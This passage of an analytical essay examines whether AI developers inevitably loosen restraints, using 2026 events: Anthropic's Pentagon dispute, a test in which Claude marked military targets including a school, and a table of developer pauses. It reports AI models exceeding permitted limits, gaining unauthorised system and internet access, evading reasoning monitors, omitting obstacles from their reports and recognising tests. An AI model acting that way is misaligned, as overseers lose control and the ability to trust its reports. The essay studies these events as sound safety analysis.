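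The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Michael kept negotiating. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

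Anthropic could afford to lose its main agreement with the department, which was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue per year. Hegseth's order threatened far more revenue because it also affected Anthropic's other customers. More than a hundred of them contacted the company with concerns, and Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

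A commercial rival has no comparable way to punish a company for keeping a restraint. Under Premise 4, law and government might limit competition, but in this dispute the government itself demanded looser terms.

### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

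Michael had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't access a model once the military had installed it, and the government's lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, so her ruling protects a company from punishment for speaking out but not from losing sales.

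In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a single company's financial losses against the prospect of a court managing how the department obtained AI during a war. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the department.

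Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that only its actions mattered, so a company could be a supply chain risk without any bad motive. It said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in military work, but other federal agencies may still use it.

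The majority's reasoning also bears on AI systems with good goals. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. If a supplier signed an "any lawful use" clause but trained its AI not to want to help with mass surveillance, the department could make the same complaint, and perhaps a stronger one, since the AI would refuse without anyone enforcing a contract. Proponents of the goals-not-restraints doctrine hoped that good goals would outlast barriers, but a powerful customer may consider both to be defects.

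Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The majority had rejected Anthropic's claim that the department was retaliating for its views on AI safety, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The company argued that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided when he wrote on 20 November.

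### What did the rivals accept?

Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a staff memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater".

OpenAI, by contrast, said in national security principles published on 8 July that its defense contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The limits on surveillance and weapons sound very close to the ones for which the department blacklisted Anthropic.

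The department may have accepted terms from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic, which would fit Lin's finding that the department was punishing criticism. Or OpenAI's limits may be weaker than they sound. A ban on using AI to "direct" autonomous weapons might still let it propose targets for a person to approve. Each company had an interest in having its own account believed.

The department had nearly finished a fast-tracked migration of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September, more than six months after the ultimatum, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In March, the military was still relying on Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to the Washington Post, as cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

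Under the loosening argument, this counts as replacement by a freer rival. Anthropic kept its bans, but they no longer covered the classified work that had moved to other suppliers. The move would hardly count as loosening, however, if the new suppliers' contracts contain much the same bans, as OpenAI claims its contracts do. The department also gave up a model whose "exquisite capabilities" Hegseth had praised in February, and spent months replacing it.

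Anthropic's refusal is still strong evidence against the claim that operators inevitably give way. The company kept its two bans even though it was threatened with losing billions of dollars and its customer had other suppliers. But it could rely on its fast-growing commercial sales, and a judge suspended much of the punishment within a month. A smaller company that depended on defense contracts might well have signed. Anthropic had also conceded most of the other restrictions before it refused, as expected under premise 3.

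### A willing model

Anthropic defended its ban on autonomous warfare in negotiations and in court, but its commercial models readily pick targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a test that Vals AI, an American evaluation firm, published in November 2026. Researchers showed AI models computer-generated battlefield scenes from a drone's viewpoint and asked the models to draw boxes around military targets.

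Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to plain requests, and some of the boxes it drew were around ambulances and civilians. In real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound, Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. No filter blocked any of the requests, although the same companies filter requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

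These results came despite rules Anthropic had announced on 8 October, which forbid customers from using Claude to build targeting software. The company called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards.

Within a year, Claude became much more willing to mark targets on satellite images. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did so in 6% of responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. The researchers link the change to a new version of the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, which drops the old version's emphasis on peacefulness. Military demand is a poor explanation, since Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon for most of that time. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%.

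Vals tested commercial models on still images, and marking a vehicle in a picture is very different from firing at it. But if an army obtained Opus 5.5 without being bound by Anthropic's contract, the model's training would do little to stop the model from choosing targets.

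## When have operators kept or tightened restraints?

On several occasions in 2026, an AI developer accepted a loss to keep or add a restraint, as when Anthropic refused to give up its last two bans on military use. These cases bear on premise 4, that nothing outside the competition stops operators from loosening restraints, and on the word "inevitably". They are easy to overrate, though, because the argument may require only that one operator give way.

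### Ten decisions in 2026

| When | Restraint | Trigger | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos Preview off general sale | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | About two months, until a filtered successor | Access for more than 150 organisations by June |
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | Faulty environments arriving faster than staff could check them | About a month | Anthropic reinstated faulty environments once fixed |
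| Disclosed 20 July | OpenAI pauses internal use of a long-running model | The model went beyond its permitted limits | Not disclosed | Limited access returned, with monitoring |
| 12 June | Export controls lead Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A reported way round Fable 5's filter | 19 days for Fable 5 | Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter |
| July and August | OpenAI stops some training | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Training resumed under tighter isolation |
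| July and August | Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Claude models' unauthorised access to real systems | Several weeks for the training | Most work had resumed by 31 August |
| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra in stages | Its first "Critical" rating for cyber ability | No end date | Testers got the advanced cyber abilities first |
| September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | A research model reached the internet without permission | Probably 11 days or less | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
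| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short on staying within its authority | Permanent | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model's main training | No incident | At least six weeks | Start planned for January |

Most of this information comes from the developers, and a company has no reason to announce a pause that it considered and rejected. The table therefore shows that developers sometimes restrain themselves to their own disadvantage, but it doesn't show how often they choose not to.

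### Holding a model back before an accident

Anthropic chose not to sell Claude Mythos Preview generally, although it beat the company's best product on most benchmarks. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026), Anthropic limited access to a consortium of technology firms under a programme called Project Glasswing, aiming to strengthen existing software before others had models with similar abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card, a technical report on a model's abilities and risks, without also selling the model.

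WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, quotes Anthropic as saying that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that its "eventual goal" was for users to deploy models of that class safely and at scale. In early June Anthropic opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners.

The two products share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including a filter that deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. So it allowed general access after about two months but kept the most dangerous abilities behind a filter, with exceptions for vetted partners. This protects other people about as well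 as withholding the model did, if nobody gets round the filter.

Amazon researchers partly did so within days. When the US government learned of their report, it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

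The order is direct evidence against the first half of premise 4, because a government took a leading model off the market three days after its release, regardless of what its owner or customers wanted. The order was also poorly targeted, since Anthropic found that several weaker models, including two from competitors, could identify the same flaws. It therefore restricted one supplier of a capability that customers could get elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, as saying that access to Mythos shouldn't necessarily be restricted yet, because there is a large gap between understanding a flaw and using it in an attack.

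Anthropic had also imposed a less visible restraint on itself in the spring of 2026. Developers train models by trial and reward in large numbers of artificial tasks, called environments, and a badly made environment can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic was producing environments faster than its staff could review the ones that automatic checks flagged. In April it began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments it used for its products. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of these environments and reinstated those only after fixing them.

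As with the review queue described earlier, more work was arriving than the reviewers could handle. Anthropic stopped new work from coming in instead of waiving the review. The remedy was incomplete, because the company later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer than they should have been.

Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

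### Stopping after something went wrong

OpenAI's first pause of the year came after it let some staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model kept looking for ways past its limits when earlier models would have given up. In one case, the model published results on a public site despite being told to share them only inside the company.

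OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It also built a monitor that checks everything the model has done in a session, since a series of acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable one. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

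OpenAI said that the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it had since been tuning them to interrupt people less without weakening them. This could be the first step in a gradual loosening, or an honest engineer's fix for a monitor that raises too many false alarms. Telling the two apart would require the monitor's record of missed cases before and after the tuning, which OpenAI didn't publish.

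The attack on Hugging Face in July led to a larger stoppage, including the two-week training pause mentioned earlier. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI decided case by case which halted research runs could resume. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The company said that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

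Under one of the new rules, if the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. Hurried users of coding agents, by contrast, tend to let an action go ahead unless they notice something wrong with it.

Anthropic paused some of its own work after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of this work had resumed with extra monitoring, but some environments were still waiting for human review or a better monitor.

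Going by Anthropic's account, both it and OpenAI appear to have held back some training in the same weeks, although they had no agreement to do so. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, which ought to have made delays especially unwelcome. The account complicates Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published twelve days earlier, which contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's position that a pause on its most capable models wasn't required if it followed its own safeguards.

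OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India dated that incident to 20 September, while Associated Press linked the pause to events during the summer. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws the agents found. When training resumed, the models no longer had internet access.

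If the September pause began on 20 September, the two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year. That total excludes the time OpenAI's research lost to tighter controls afterwards and the longer hold on its largest run. But the pauses were short compared with the several-month lead that a top American developer may have over its followers.

### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber ability, its first model to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It began releasing the model on 3 September but limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and planned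 a wider programme for defenders to follow.

OpenAI supported the release with evidence that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to misbehave. In tests that tempted models to attack off-limits systems instead of doing a hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them 56% of the time without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. The company also warned users to expect more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, so before imposing the restraint, it was already planning to loosen it.

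The result with the bait deserves some suspicion. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for the later model, Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of when it was being tested. A model that recognises a trap and avoids it gives much the same result as one that wouldn't misbehave anywhere. The hostile AI in Bostrom's sandbox would have given that result too.

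On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authority and how it reported its work to users. This is a stronger case of restraint than a staged release, because OpenAI gave up selling a model it had already trained.

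OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that this was days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI's safety report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

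A failure to mention known obstacles closely resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. But the published comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may have been far better than GPT-6.1 and still slightly worse than GPT-6. OpenAI also said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Without figures for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or OpenAI lowered that standard.

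### Erosion or sound adjustment?

Most of these restraints ended or were replaced by milder ones within weeks. A proponent of the loosening argument could say that each pause lasted until it became expensive, and that the developer then found a reason to think the danger had passed.

Temporary restraints are normal in safety engineering. The American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for about 20 months after two crashes, then let it fly again once Boeing had changed the design. Few people would say the grounding should have been permanent. A pause is meant to end, so it should be judged by whether the conditions for ending it were good and whether anybody checked that the developer had met them.

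The developers did fairly well on the first point. They replaced each training pause with other measures, usually closer monitoring and better isolation, and the models that resumed training in October had less access than before. If competition were simply loosening restraints, we'd expect developers to return to the old arrangements or looser ones.

The checking was weaker than in Boeing's case, because OpenAI and Anthropic decided when their own training could resume, while Boeing had no such say over when its aircraft could fly again. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but in late October the two groups said that they hadn't verified the fixes. The developers may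 have judged correctly, but they were judging their own work while a rival was gaining on them.

Even after a pause to improve safeguards, more dangerous actions can get through if the new model attempts more of them. Suppose a monitor stops 90% of a model's dangerous actions, and after a pause a better one stops 95%. If the old model attempts 100 such actions a year and its more capable successor attempts 300, then 10 get through in the first year and 15 in the next. If the successor attempts only 50, because its developer has also improved its goals, two or three get through. Judging whether a pause worked therefore requires knowing how the model behaves as well as how effective the restraint is, which is a point in favor of the goals-not-restraints doctrine.

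### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the automation of AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that automation. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools, including technical ones, for pacing it.

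The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who have more influence than most over whether their companies slow down. They asked for the means to slow the field but didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. In the statement, they endorsed premise 2 almost word for word. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training on their own initiative that summer, so the pressure the signatories described wasn't strong enough to prevent short pauses.

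On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry-wide effort to coordinate the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed and would match that commitment, and Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

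Others refused. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it can't be enforced in court.

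CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same January date. None of the published dates involves slowing anything down, but if the companies keep to them, the auditors could supply some of the checking that the summer's pauses lacked.

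Amodei went further on 30 November with the six-week delay described earlier. It moves pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building Anthropic's next flagship model, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he said no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security hadn't improved enough by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research runs continue, so the delay will set progress back by less than six weeks.

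Amodei also argued that voluntary measures weren't enough and only a law could ensure widespread compliance. He wants companies to assess risks before they train a model, and regulators to be able to ban the release of a dangerous one. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. These proposals are partly self-interested, because laws that bind everyone would suit companies that have already paid for their safeguards. They could still be good laws, and we'd expect the same proposals from a company that wants to be careful and fears losing to one that doesn't.

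ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the usual objection to such laws, that China would overtake a country that slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models, methods and published ideas to learn from. If American companies kept new models private for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have six months' fewer of them to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

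These are one analyst's estimates, and they depend on Chinese developers learning mainly from released products, not from stolen secrets or staff gossip. Holding back releases also doesn't slow the growth of a company's internal capabilities. And the reasoning barely applies to Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI, which can advance quite well on its own. But if the reasoning is right, leaders lose less through restraint than the Oxford race model implies, because in that model the runner-up's ability doesn't depend on the leader's.

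### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint on profitable technologies is far more common than people in AI safety tended to assume. Her examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. She noted that American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about half a million people a year.

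Her most useful example for the loosening argument is genetic modification of people. It might give a country an economic advantage, yet hardly anyone pursues it, even without an explicit agreement between countries. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of two babies. A court sent him to prison the following year, and no wave of imitators followed. One operator broke the restraint, as the argument predicts, but this didn't lead to general loosening because the harm was limited and a government punished him.

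Some of the technologies on Grace's list may not have been worth much, as she conceded about certain weapons. Customers can buy a more capable AI today and see the benefit within the hour, whereas modified embryos would take decades to show benefits, and many parents wouldn't want them. Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection that nobody has permanently given up a general technology with many uses still applies to most of her cases.

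Recombinant DNA, which biologists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, is closer to AI in its range of uses. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments. Researchers observed the moratorium until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California proposed replacing it with precautions graded by risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in 1976 and prohibited some experiments. It relaxed the guidelines substantially from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most such experiments needed no special approval.

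Several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria, and in 1977 one at the University of California, San Francisco, used genetic material that the NIH hadn't yet certified. A rival team from Harvard followed the rules and travelled to a British government laboratory that had the strict containment required. A supporter of the loosening argument could point out that the rules weakened within three years, just as the technology was becoming profitable.

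But biologists had also found evidence that they needed less protection. Their experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria they used were very unlikely to survive and spread outside the laboratory, and years of work had passed without the feared epidemics. Relaxing the rules was probably right. In 2026, by contrast, AI developers mainly gained evidence that their safeguards had improved, while the systems they were guarding against became more capable.

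### What "inevitably" requires

The argument that release is inevitable depends on small risks accumulating across operators and years. Suppose ten operators each have a confined AI that could do irreparable harm if freed, and each has only a 5% chance of releasing it in any year, independently of the others. As with Yudkowsky's ten projects, the chance that none of them releases its AI in the first year is about 60%. After ten years it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so at least one release is nearly certain.

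This result depends on each operator's yearly chance of releasing the AI staying at 5%. If that chance halves every year, to 2.5%, then 1.25% and so on, the probability that nobody ever releases the AI settles at about 36%, and most of the danger comes in the first few years. If the chance declines more slowly, from 5% in the first year to a half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the probability that nobody releases the AI keeps falling toward zero.

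| Chance that none of the ten has released the AI after | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator's chance stays at 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | Practically 0% |
| It falls to a half, a third, a quarter of 5%, and so on | 60% | 31% | 23% | 7% |
| It halves every year | 60% | 37% | 36% | 36% |

In the middle row, release is still mathematically inevitable because the chance of avoiding it keeps shrinking towards zero, but it shrinks so slowly that people would probably have decades to address the problem in some other way. Release is strictly inevitable only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit over time, and that is alarming only if the sum grows quickly.

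If all ten operators always make the same choice, the chance of no release in ten years rises from 0.6% to 60%, the same as for a single operator. A law that cut each operator's yearly chance of release from 5% to 0.5% would have about the same effect, even if the operators still chose independently.

The calculation also treats the first release as final, which doesn't fit the systems of 2026. OpenAI's agents got out and did real damage, and the company then confined them more tightly. When operators can restore restraints, it matters how quickly they do so. If an operator has a 10% chance each month of loosening a restraint, and a 30% chance each month of restoring it once loose, the restraint will be loose about a quarter of the time in the long run. The operator will almost certainly loosen it eventually, but we can't infer much about the amount of harm from that.

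Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, make a modern version of the argument that restraints will eventually loosen. If people fail to manage economic and strategic pressures, they expect AI systems to get wider access and more permissions until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which a malfunction or bad goals could cause a loss of control. They think society would then be highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever, because even an AI with good goals can malfunction, but they give no numerical estimate. They propose keeping the vulnerability suspended indefinitely through monitoring, emergency plans and limits on deployment.

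They are recommending that people keep lowering the yearly chance in the table. The developers' new monitoring and isolation may be doing that for the leading companies. However, the number of operators can grow as the technology gets cheaper and open-weight models catch up. If each operator's chance halved every year but the number of operators doubled, the changes would cancel out, and the chance of going ten years without a release would return to about 0.7%.
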